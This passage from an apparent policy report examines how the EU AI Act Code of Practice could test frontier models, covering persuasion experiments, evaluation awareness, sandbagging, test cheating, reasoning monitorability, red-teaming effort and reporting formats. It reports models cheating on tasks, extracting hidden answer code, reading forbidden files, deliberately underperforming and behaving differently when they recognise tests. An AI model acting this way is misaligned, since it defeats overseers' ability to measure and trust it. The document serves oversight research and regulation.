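| Share remaining on voting day | 40% | 14–100% | 0.014–0.1 |
| Share surviving counter-messages | 50% | 25–100% | 0.02–0.08 |

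Even if each point of opinion became a percentage point of the vote, 0.04 points would be only 4,000 votes. That could decide a very close referendum but not an ordinary one. Attention and reach matter most in this example, followed by decay. The shift per conversation, which researchers have measured most carefully, matters least. Hackenburg and colleagues warn in both projects that people outside a paid study may be unwilling to spend so long discussing politics with a machine.

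A popular assistant already has many people's attention, which a campaign has to win. If half of the voters discussed road charges with the same assistant just before the vote, and it moved them by only 1 point, the average change across all voters would be 0.5 points, about 12 times the change the campaign produced. The provider, or someone who tampered with the model, could therefore have more influence than an outside group with a much more persuasive chatbot.

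The calculation doesn't apply to high-stakes decision-makers, the other target of manipulation named in the Code. A single conversation with a minister could matter a great deal, and none of these experiments tested people in such positions.

### Whether manipulation is a dangerous capability at all

The EU's Code and Google DeepMind treat manipulation as a danger to test for before release, but OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks only risks it considers plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. It handles persuasion by prohibiting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

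Supporters of testing argue that small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society, which is one reason Akbulut and colleagues measure low-level effects. Supporters can now also cite evidence that models persuade people better than professionals do. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that influence could pass to whoever controls the best models, and that a model with harmful aims might persuade the people meant to audit it.

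OpenAI's criteria fit the evidence fairly well. Most of the persuasive effect fades, and any harm would probably build up over months, leaving time to respond. Persuasion is also a normal part of democratic life, and cheap AI advocacy might help small charities compete with rich opponents. But a referendum result can be hard to reverse, even if voters' opinions shift back within weeks.

Another objection is that the AI Act counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and persuasion may not depend much on having such a model. In the 2025 experiments, ten times as much training computation added only about 1.6 points. With the reward model choosing its replies, the small Llama model was as persuasive as a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training the Llama model took about 7.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, less than a tenth of the Act's threshold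 for presuming high-impact capabilities. This comparison overstates the small model's ability, because the reward model was built on GPT-4o. Still, restricting only the largest models would probably leave campaigns with good alternatives.

On balance, the case for testing is stronger than the case for withholding a model because of its results. The tests are cheap, and a small bias would do the most damage in the models with the most users. But a high persuasion score alone doesn't show that releasing a model would let a determined campaign do much more than it already could.

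### Consent and deception in the experiments

Researchers testing whether a chatbot can manipulate people can't tell participants exactly what is happening to them. If participants knew the chatbot was about to manipulate them, they would be on their guard, and researchers would learn little about influence that people can't detect. But participants can't fully consent to what researchers hide from them.

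Akbulut and colleagues told some participants they were trying out an investment platform or a health service. The funds, supplements and political groups were all invented, and participants could not leave the browser window to check. Afterwards the researchers explained the deception in a video and a text, and made participants pass a quiz to show they had understood. An ethics committee inside Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work. Hackenburg and colleagues obtained informed consent and approval from a university ethics committee, although participants did not know whether they were talking to a machine.

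Telling participants the truth afterwards may not undo the change in their opinions. Participants in the 2026 experiments still held slightly different political opinions months later. In the 2025 experiments, about a fifth of the models' claims were inaccurate, so some participants probably left with false beliefs. A standard could require researchers to correct the specific false claims each participant heard and let participants withdraw their data once they know the experiment's purpose.

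These limits also make the tests less realistic. Researchers can't ethically try to talk a lonely teenager into handing over savings, so they use healthy adults and small sums, much as biological trials use harmless viruses. The results probably understate what a model could do to vulnerable people.

The data are also hazardous, because records of which conversations persuaded people could help someone train a more persuasive model. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on 56,283 conversations from their own experiments. Partly because of the risk of misuse, they published only 24 example transcripts from the 2026 project. The AI Office would need secure access to such records to check a provider's claims, but publishing them would be a mistake.

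### What a standard would have to fix

The scientific panel, which had not chosen a method by late November 2026, would have to decide whether to compare models with people. Beating a champion debater is a poor threshold, since a model that only matched an ordinary person could still hold a million conversations at once. Comparing models with people is also expensive. Canvassers cost £140 an hour, so the talking time for their 975 conversations about politics came to roughly £30,000. A better routine test would compare each new model with a control group and an older model, and use human professionals only occasionally.

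The choice of population matters more. None of the experiments described here took place in the EU, although Akbulut and colleagues cite one by other researchers that included Poland. Their own results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures, so British results may not hold in Bulgaria or Portugal. A test needs about 360 initially opposed people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 31% to 41% in the share who switch sides. Testing two groups in each of the EU's 24 official languages would therefore require about 17,000 people. Paying them £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 experiments, for half an hour each would cost about £100,000. The companies concerned can afford that, and they could start with a few languages.

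Tests would be more informative if they measured people's opinions after a month rather than after a few minutes. A provider can't easily wait a month before every release, so it could report the immediate effect first and the later one when it is available. The panel could also ask providers to report how accurate the model's claims are. Because an effect on opinions does not guarantee an effect on behaviour, it could also ask them to test the model's effect on one decision involving real money.

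The threshold is the hardest choice because the harm is spread thinly across many people. A limit such as 10 points per conversation would catch models that have been public for over a year, and it would ignore how many people use them. The AI Office could instead publish a few standard scenarios like the referendum, fix the assumptions about decay and counter-messages, and have each provider enter its measured shift and its real number of users. The threshold would then apply to the estimated effect on the population. A separate limit could cover how often a model uses manipulative tactics without being asked, since a provider can reduce that by retraining the model. Experts would first need to agree more closely on which tactics count as manipulative.

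## Checking whether the model behaves differently under test

The biological, cyber and manipulation tests described so far rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test much as it would elsewhere. This assumption can fail if the model recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness), deliberately does worse than it can (sandbagging), or reaches its score by a route the testers did not intend (cheating).

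| What the model does | Effect on a capability test | Effect on a propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises the test | None by itself, but it makes sandbagging and cheating easier | Usually makes the model look safer, but can make it look worse if it decides that a simulated attack harms nobody |
| Underperforms deliberately | The score is too low | Misbehaviour that needs the hidden skill doesn't appear |
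| Cheats | The score is too high if cheating counts as success, and may be too low if it counts as failure | Reveals a willingness to break rules |

Counting cheating as failure can make a score too low because a model that took a shortcut might also have managed the task honestly.

### How often models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. Because the researchers asked outright, these scores are roughly an upper limit on what the models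 can detect, provided they answered honestly.

Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions a test unprompted in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Hobbhahn (2025) also gives the 20.6% figure in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, but the summary of his talk links a starting figure of 1–2% to an Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the final figure is more certain than the size of the rise.

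A year later, Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, according to OpenAI's system card. GPT-5.5 made them in 27.7% of runs at the high setting. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

Developers don't have to teach models to look for tests. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) found that OpenAI's o3 and newer models reasoned more about grading and oversight as OpenAI trained them to be more capable.

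Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. Hobbhahn reports that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of a test, and less when researchers added it. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about tests had little effect on their behaviour. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work, Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded the cases where either model showed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. Evaluators should therefore check whether awareness changed a result before discarding that result.

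### One model, three time horizons

METR's time horizon for software tasks shows how much cheating can distort a result. To estimate this measure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced, METR times human experts on a large set of tasks and runs the model on each one, about 8 times according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

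p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)<sup>b</sup>)

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time. With *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1, the model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

A four-hour horizon doesn't mean the model can work for four hours, and it doesn't carry over to other kinds of work. METR (2026) warned in January that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by looking at the screen. It also said the usual error was a factor of about two in either direction, and larger for the newest models.

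In June, METR reported that it detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Sol exploited bugs in the tests or used methods that the tasks prohibited, and once extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depends on how METR treats the runs in which Sol cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
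|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given, as it exceeds what the tasks can measure |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Discarding the runs in which Sol cheated left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. It would also inflate the horizon if Sol mostly cheated on tasks it could not otherwise do.

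The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every 4.2 months, the rate AISI calculated from METR's data, that gap is about 19 months of progress. A regulator with a 40-hour threshold would place Sol well below it under METR's usual rule and above it under either of the other rules. Sol's rank among models is also uncertain. At 11.3 hours, it is level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

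For a regulator who needs one number, the 11.3-hour estimate is the best choice for comparing Sol with earlier models, because METR scored those models by the same rule, but it is a poor basis for declaring Sol safe. METR itself relied on other evidence, including OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, when it judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. The best remedy would be to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks on which Sol cheated, so that the estimate depends less on the scoring rule.

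### Reading what the model wrote

Finding a shortcut or a remark about the test in the record of a run proves much more than finding neither. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that don't reason in writing mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware of them. Outside evaluators may also see too little of the record. When AISI tested Astra through the service ordinary users get, up to 80% of the summaries of its reasoning were missing from long simulated cyber runs.

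Written reasoning is also becoming a weaker source of evidence. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra in September, reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's and less likely to include incriminating information. Astra's system card attributes most of the decline to shorter and less informative reasoning. Astra also needs to write less, as AISI estimated that it could solve maths problems with a 50% time horizon of 30.9 minutes without writing any reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra trying to underperform covertly.

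OpenAI stresses that most of its evidence of evasion comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer rules than Sol overall. Monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning generally do better, but they have trouble detecting deliberate underperformance, because it looks like an honest mistake. Fortune (2026) reports that some safety experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent its new architecture set, because other companies might extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

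METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's faults were visible, because if OpenAI could detect and report ordinary cheating, it would probably notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Making the test look like real use

An evaluator can run the same task in an obviously artificial setting and in a realistic one. Different behaviour suggests that the setting mattered, but a model that behaves the same in both may have recognised both as tests.

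Providers can also replay old conversations with a new model. In *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, OpenAI researchers tested this method on GPT-5.4. For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate in real use later rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

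OpenAI still considers artificial tests better for rare, severe risks. Its simulation for Astra covered 54,218 coding tasks, and none received the most serious flag. If the tasks were independent, the true rate could still plausibly be about 1 in 18,000, which could mean many incidents in a widely used product. Replays of everyday work are also unlikely to show whether a model can help with a biological weapon. Outsiders rarely have private conversations to replay. OpenAI has tested public conversations as a substitute, but warns that old conversations may not reveal the same failures as current use.

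After release, the provider can compare test results with how the model behaves in real use. This is the most direct check on whether the tests were realistic, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release. Monitoring the model inside the company before release would give earlier evidence, though staff use a model differently from the public.

### Training the model and looking inside it

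Further training is the most promising way to recover a hidden ability. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested it in a contest at AISI (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were not trained to underperform, but had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A second team had to identify which models were hiding abilities.

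Without training the models, the second team spent up to 160 person-hours and classified one of the five correctly. It missed one of the underperforming models and wrongly flagged all three honest ones. When the rules allowed training, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct example of the task restored full performance in both underperforming models, but it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so the team still couldn't tell them apart.

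A capability test is meant to show what the model can do, so the regulator can use the higher score whether the model was hiding the ability or only needed practice. The difference matters when the regulator is deciding whether to trust the model.

Training has other limits. It worked only with examples from the task itself, which for a biological weapon would be hazardous or might not exist. Outside evaluators also need permission to train the model. Both underperforming models came from Llama 3.3 70B. Taylor and colleagues also caution that underperformance tied to a password may be easier to overcome than underperformance that a model developed on its own.

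Evaluators with access to a model's internal activity can train a probe, a simple statistical classifier, to look for signs of deception or awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 on the scale that Li and colleagues used. Those scores are well above chance but too low to settle an individual case. In AISI's contest, a probe correctly flagged one underperforming model but also raised false alarms over harmless habits such as double negatives.

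Researchers can also change the model's internal activity. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activity so that it behaved as it did with real users. They knew what they had trained into the model, but an evaluator who adjusts an unfamiliar model can't be sure that the new behaviour is what users would see.

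### Whether a low score still means anything

These problems make only low scores doubtful, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks. If it really takes over the simulated hospital network, it has the skill, whether or not it detected the test. Capability tests are therefore still useful, even if, as a sceptic could argue, a model clever enough to be dangerous is also clever enough to fool the testers.

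The reply is right about capability, as long as someone has checked that the model didn't cheat. It doesn't work as well for propensity, because a model may misbehave in a simulation because it thinks nothing there is real.

A low score also keeps some value. Suppose that the AI Office starts with a 30% suspicion that a model can take over the network. The test detects the skill in 90% of capable models that try their best, and never in models without it. If a share *q* of capable models would successfully hide the skill, the chance that a model with a low score is capable after all is

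0.3 × [1 − 0.9(1 − q)] / (0.3 × [1 − 0.9(1 − q)] + 0.7)

If no capable model hides the skill, the low score cuts the probability that this model has it from 30% to 4%. If half of them hide it, the probability falls only to 19%, and if all of them do, it stays at 30%. Nobody knows *q* for current models, and it may rise as they improve. Further training and the other checks help because they make hiding harder, which restores some of the low score's value as evidence.

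### A rule for reporting results

A standard could link the safety margin that the Code of Practice requires to the checks an evaluator has made, with a rule along these lines:

- A success proves the capability once the evaluator has confirmed that the model did not cheat.
- A low score means only that the evaluator did not find the capability under the stated conditions. The report must give the rate of test awareness, any difference between artificial and realistic settings, the score after further training, and any check that the evaluator could not make.
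- If the treatment of cheating decides whether a model reaches a threshold, the provider must act on the higher score until a repaired test settles the matter.
- Good behaviour in a propensity test that the model recognised is inconclusive unless the evaluator can show that recognition made no difference.

In the hospital example, the model might take over the network without cheating in 3 of 20 attempts, cheat in 4 and fail in 13. Its score would be 15% if cheating counted as failure, which is below the 30% trigger, and 35% if cheating counted as success, which is above it. The company would have to add safeguards at once. It could remove them if it closed the loophole, reran the test and found that the model still scored below the trigger.

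This rule would sometimes burden the provider of a harmless model, but it would also give companies a reason to build tests with fewer loopholes. Li and colleagues recommend reporting awareness scores alongside safety results. But a standard should not limit how often a model may mention a test. A provider could meet that limit by training the model to stop mentioning tests, and evaluators would lose one of the few signs that a model recognizes it is being tested.

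## How developers' red-teaming and reports feed into regulation

The AI Office learns most of what it knows about a new model from the company that built it. The company runs most of the tests, tries to break its own safeguards, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and reports the results to the office.

### From the first test to the weeks after release

Companies differ in the details, but a release that follows the Code of Practice goes through roughly five stages:

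1. The company measures what the model can do with its safeguards off, often using a "helpful-only" version that rarely refuses a request.
2. It switches the safeguards on and has people, and sometimes other models, try to get round them. The Code requires more thorough testing the more the company relies on a safeguard to justify the release.
3. It compares the risk from the unprotected model with the risk when the safeguards are on, and judges whether what remains is acceptable.
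4. It releases the model, restricts it (for example to vetted users), or holds it back for more work.
5. After release, it looks for misuse and new weaknesses. It can use customers' reports, payments to people who find flaws, and searches of public forums and known malware.

The second stage often repeats, because a company that learns of a way around a safeguard has to fix the safeguard and test it again. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reran methods that had worked in earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked.

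The Code sets deadlines for companies to tell the AI Office when a released model contributes to serious harm. Companies have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as harm to someone's health. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only suspects that involvement is reasonably likely.

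### One model, two releases

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 blocks fewer of them and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Anthropic based its conclusions about the model on very different kinds of evidence.

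| Conclusion | What it mainly rests on | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The model may help people with basic training to make known weapons (CB-1) | Test scores | The scored tests involve no laboratory work |
| It can't replace the rare experts needed for novel weapons (CB-2) | Expert judgement | The panels were small and disagreed |
| It doesn't dramatically speed up AI research | Staff's judgement and internal figures, supported by METR's outside tests | Anthropic has redacted many of the figures |
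| Nobody has found a critical way round Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards | Red-teaming | The value depends on how hard the testers tried |
| The manipulation test is inconclusive | A high score that Anthropic set aside | Anthropic made that decision itself |

The evidence on CB-1 is the most straightforward. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable, and 0.58 on a virology quiz on which experts averaged 0.22. The card's summary states that the model has CB-1 capabilities, but the main text says only that Anthropic treats it as having them because the company can't be sure whether it does. Although the safeguards are the same either way, a regulator should know which the company believes.

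For CB-2, some of the scores count against the conclusion. In a test by the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, models analysed unpublished data on RNA sequences and designed new sequences. Mythos 5.1 predicted the sequences' behaviour better than 90% of 57 skilled human participants. Anthropic considers such tests necessary but not sufficient, and relied on specialists who had worked with the model. They found that it rarely produced new ideas, presented plans too optimistically and made mistakes that only an expert would notice.

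The specialists differed in how they rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts rated it as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, a third gave it 0, and the biology experts' median rating was 2. In another exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists on a defence against an engineered crop disease, and graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of generalists. This is some evidence against Anthropic's conclusion, because CB-2 is about whether a model can replace scarce experts, but the exercise had only five teams.

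The experts also mostly used an earlier, helpful-only version, whose faults Anthropic suspects were somewhat worse than those of the finished model. Since the case against CB-2 rests on these faults, using the earlier version may make the finished model look safer than it is. Anthropic acknowledges that this modestly reduces confidence in the result. It also gave the model stricter biological safeguards than it gave weaker models, so the release doesn't depend entirely on this judgement.

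Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in the test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic rated this a minor incident.

The manipulation result is the most questionable. A version of the model without safeguards ran simulated influence campaigns and scored in the "Tier 2" range of Anthropic's own scale. Anthropic called this inconclusive because the test seems saturated and the targets were simulated. Those are good reasons, as models behave quite differently towards simulated people. But when Anthropic had a similar doubt about biology, it treated the model as if it had crossed the threshold, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why it didn't do the same here.

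### What "no failure found" is worth

A capability test shows whether a model without safeguards could help five criminals attack a hospital network, while red-teaming the safeguards shows whether the criminals could get that help from the product on sale.

Suppose the unprotected model takes over the network in 60% of attempts, and the criminals have a 2% chance of getting round the safeguards. Their chance of taking over the network is then 0.60 × 0.02, or 1.2%, which the company might accept. If somebody publishes a reliable way round the safeguards, that chance rises to 60%, although the model has not changed. The Code therefore calls for companies to consider how likely a safeguard is to become less effective, as well as whether it works now.

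Refusal rates also overstate a model's resistance to attackers who can keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made five would get at least one answer from Astra about 36% of the time, and from Sol about 93% of the time. These figures cover only the models' own refusals, not the further filters in the released product. The Astra system card has a better measure for longer conversations, which counts the model as successful only if it resists every attack within a given number of attempts.

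When red-teamers find nothing, the value of the result depends on their effort. If they spend 1,000 hours without getting through, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3 successes per 1,000 hours, by the same rule of thumb as for a run of failed attempts (3 divided by *n*). People who want to misuse the model, if they are no more skilled than the testers, could then find as many as 30 ways through in 10,000 hours, and they need only one if they share it. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded on the limits of its alignment results, noting that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

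A standard for red-teaming reports should therefore require at least these details:

- Hours: the total, the number of people, and how long it took to find each weakness. For automated attacks, the number of attempts.
- Skill: the testers' experience in defeating safeguards and in the subject itself. Someone who is good at getting round a filter may not recognise a dangerous answer about virology.
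- Budget: spending on pay, prizes and computing.
- Access: which version and which safeguards the testers faced, what they knew about how the safeguards worked, and whether the company would have closed their accounts as it would a real attacker's.

The report should also identify which weaknesses the company fixed and who checked the fixes. The company could publish all of this without describing any red-teaming method that worked.

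The Code already requires companies to tell the AI Office what access and resources their testers had, but it sets no format or minimum for red-teaming. Its rules on protecting models from theft offer a possible yardstick. In those rules, Samwald and colleagues describe one kind of attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. Ten people working full-time for three months would work about 5,000 hours, roughly five times as many as the team in the example. A company worried only about novices could justify less testing if it stated that this was its only concern.

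### What the AI Office receives and what the public sees

The main document under the Code is the Safety and Security Model Report. The company sends it to the AI Office and publishes a summary if one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

| | Full report to the AI Office | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All that matter for understanding the risks, with the methods, scoring and elicitation | A high-level description |
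| The model's actual answers | At least five random samples per relevant test, and more on request | None required |
| Case for release | A detailed justification, with safety margins and the conditions under which it would fail | Not specified |
| Safeguards | All of them, with their limitations | A high-level description |
| Outside testers' reports | Any available, subject to confidentiality | Not specified |
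| What the company may remove | Only what national security law requires | Anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information |
| Deadline | Release day, with a possible delay | None stated |

The full report would let the AI Office properly examine a claim such as "inconclusive", but the report has gaps. If a model cheated in 2% of its runs, five random samples would have about a 10% chance of including a run in which it cheated. The office would need about 150 samples for a 95% chance, so it should routinely use its right to ask for more. An American company that tests for weapons risks with the US government may also have to withhold some of the results.

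If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must still send an interim version that justifies the release. People could therefore use a model for three weeks before the regulator sees the complete test results.

Companies must update the report when the case for release no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also normally update it every six months, but they may skip that update if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed or if they are about to release a more capable model.

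A system card is a separate document. Companies were publishing system cards before the Code existed, and they decide what goes in them. The card for Mythos 5.1 is about 200 pages long, much more than the Code requires a company to publish, and the Code would allow Anthropic to replace it with a short summary. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which cover its security and safeguards in more depth, and expects to issue them every three to six months.

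Public detail is valuable because the outside specialists who might spot a mistake outnumber the AI Office's staff. It also lets other companies copy a good method. But outsiders have no right to ask for the unpublished parts, so only the AI Office can check whether a company left out an unwelcome result.

### Two formats for reporting a test

The Code lists what a report must contain but leaves the presentation to each company. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025) proposes a more exact standard for reporting on chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria in six categories, from why a test matters to how the company interpreted the score. A company can use it as a checklist when writing a report, and a reader can use it to judge one.

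Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were at best partly met, and seven were not met by any. Individual tests met a smaller share of the criteria. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to it, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

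None of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete result that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a regulator, because a company that doesn't specify such a result can explain away almost any score.

Two of the cases show how missing details change what a result means. In the o3 report, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a version of a virology test with one correct answer per question. On a harder version, which the test's makers recommended only later, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. In the other case, Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, Gemini was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and possibly level with them on the rest.

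The study has limits. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies weren't ignoring a standard they knew about. McCaslin also graded the reports against criteria she had helped write, although two people assessed most tests independently and the companies could object. The newer Mythos 5.1 card gives the experts' average on the virology quiz, which the Gemini report left out, and shows where its red-teaming experts disagreed. But it still gives readers no measurable way to tell whether the faults keeping the model below CB-2 have gone.

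For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built software that collects published results and combines them with information about each model and benchmark. Readers can trace an overall score to the exact part of a test and scoring rule behind it, and see warnings about missing details. Nobody has to fill in a new form, a requirement that has discouraged people from using earlier formats.

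The team applied the system to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of these details and the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so nobody could compare those results with an independent figure. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold about half the time.

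Most of these results concern ordinary public benchmarks, so they don't show how well companies document confidential tests for the AI Office. Details deep in a long document may also count as missing if the collected records omit them.

The two formats would work well together. STREAM is better for judging one company's argument, because it includes questions about how the company reached its conclusion and how long it had to consider the results before release, while Evaluation Cards are better for comparing many models. Neither covers safeguards adequately, and the current version of STREAM leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies. The AI Office could use STREAM's questions for test results and add the effort data to cover red-teaming.

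### How practice becomes a legal baseline, and the reverse

The Code requires companies to use "at least state-of-the-art" testing methods. It defines the "state of the art" as the forefront of research and technology, which goes beyond "best practice", or what providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. A company that develops a better test can therefore raise the standard for its competitors. If one provider showed that further training reliably reveals hidden abilities, the others would find it hard to defend weaker tests.

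The Code gives a material improvement in testing methods as an example of a reason to update a Model Report. A strong new protocol from a company, an institute or the scientific panel might therefore oblige providers to reconsider their earlier conclusions about models already on sale.

Companies had influenced regulators before the Code was finished. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared its third draft in detail with what leading companies already did or had promised voluntarily. Companies still have a say in how the Code works. According to the European Commission, the signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. The Commission will review the Code at least every two years, but a company can decline to sign the new version or withdraw at any time. A company that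 left would still be bound by the Act, but the AI Office has a reason to avoid changes that would drive signatories away.

The rules also shape what companies test. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the Code and a Californian law, and that may well be why it has a manipulation tier. Mondaq points out that when Anthropic limited an earlier Mythos model to selected partners, this matched a safeguard the Code suggests, staged access. Anthropic gave the risk of misuse as its reason, so this doesn't show that the Code caused the restriction. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide.

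The industry sets its own standards through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum's technical reports describe how companies assess dangerous capabilities and protect against misuse. The reports have no legal force, but the Code defines best practice by what providers accept, so a report that the leading providers agree on is good evidence of best practice.

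That makes the forum useful to the AI Office, especially for biological tests that companies will discuss with each other but not publish. It also gives the companies some control over what counts as good work under the law. A joint report will tend to recommend what every member can accept, so the AI Office should treat it as a minimum. The definition of "state of the art" supports this, since it requires more than providers already accept.

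### The charge of capture

The strongest criticism of this arrangement is that companies write the tests the regulator uses to judge them. They choose the threat model, build the test, set the threshold and interpret the score, and their shared habits then help define best practice. Regulators call it capture when an industry gains this kind of control over its own supervision. It can happen without dishonesty if a company merely notices flaws more readily in tests with alarming results than in tests with reassuring ones.

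Supporters of company-written tests reply that the companies know the most, because their staff see how a model behaves during training and learn early that a test has stopped working. Anthropic, for example, plans to drop one of its biological tests because it doubts that the scores reflect real danger. An outsider might have kept using it. If the AI Office wrote every test itself, many would be out of date before a company ran them. On this view, the companies supply the knowledge and outside reviewers can correct for the companies' interests.

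Each argument is right about its part of the problem, but the reply depends on outside review, which is still limited. Anthropic ran most of the tests on Mythos 5.1 itself, and few public results have a second source. The AI Office's right to see full reports helps, as long as its staff have time to challenge what they read.

The AI Office could reduce the danger by letting companies propose and improve tests but not retire a test or dismiss its result on their own. Anthropic recently rewrote the software for its virology quiz. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Claude Mythos 5 with the old software (0.59 to 0.56) but lower with the new software (0.55 to 0.59). Anthropic considers the differences unimportant, and it is probably right, but readers can judge this only because it published both sets of scores. The AI Office could require companies to do the same whenever they change a test. It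 could also require a company that calls an alarming result inconclusive to apply the safeguards for the higher tier until a better test settles the question.

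## Deciding who may test independently, and with what access

An outside tester who depends on the company, or sees only what the company chooses to show, does little to correct for the company's bias. The Code of Practice addresses both problems, but in general terms. Its Appendix 3.5 requires companies to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" (quoted in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by the research group GovAI). A company can skip external evaluation for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

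External tests must follow the same Appendix 3 rules on skill, access and time as the company's own tests. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, well short of the usual 20 business days. Other evaluators may have had longer, and 20 days isn't an absolute minimum under the Code, but the AI Office could reasonably ask why three days were enough.

### How the AI Office would score evaluators

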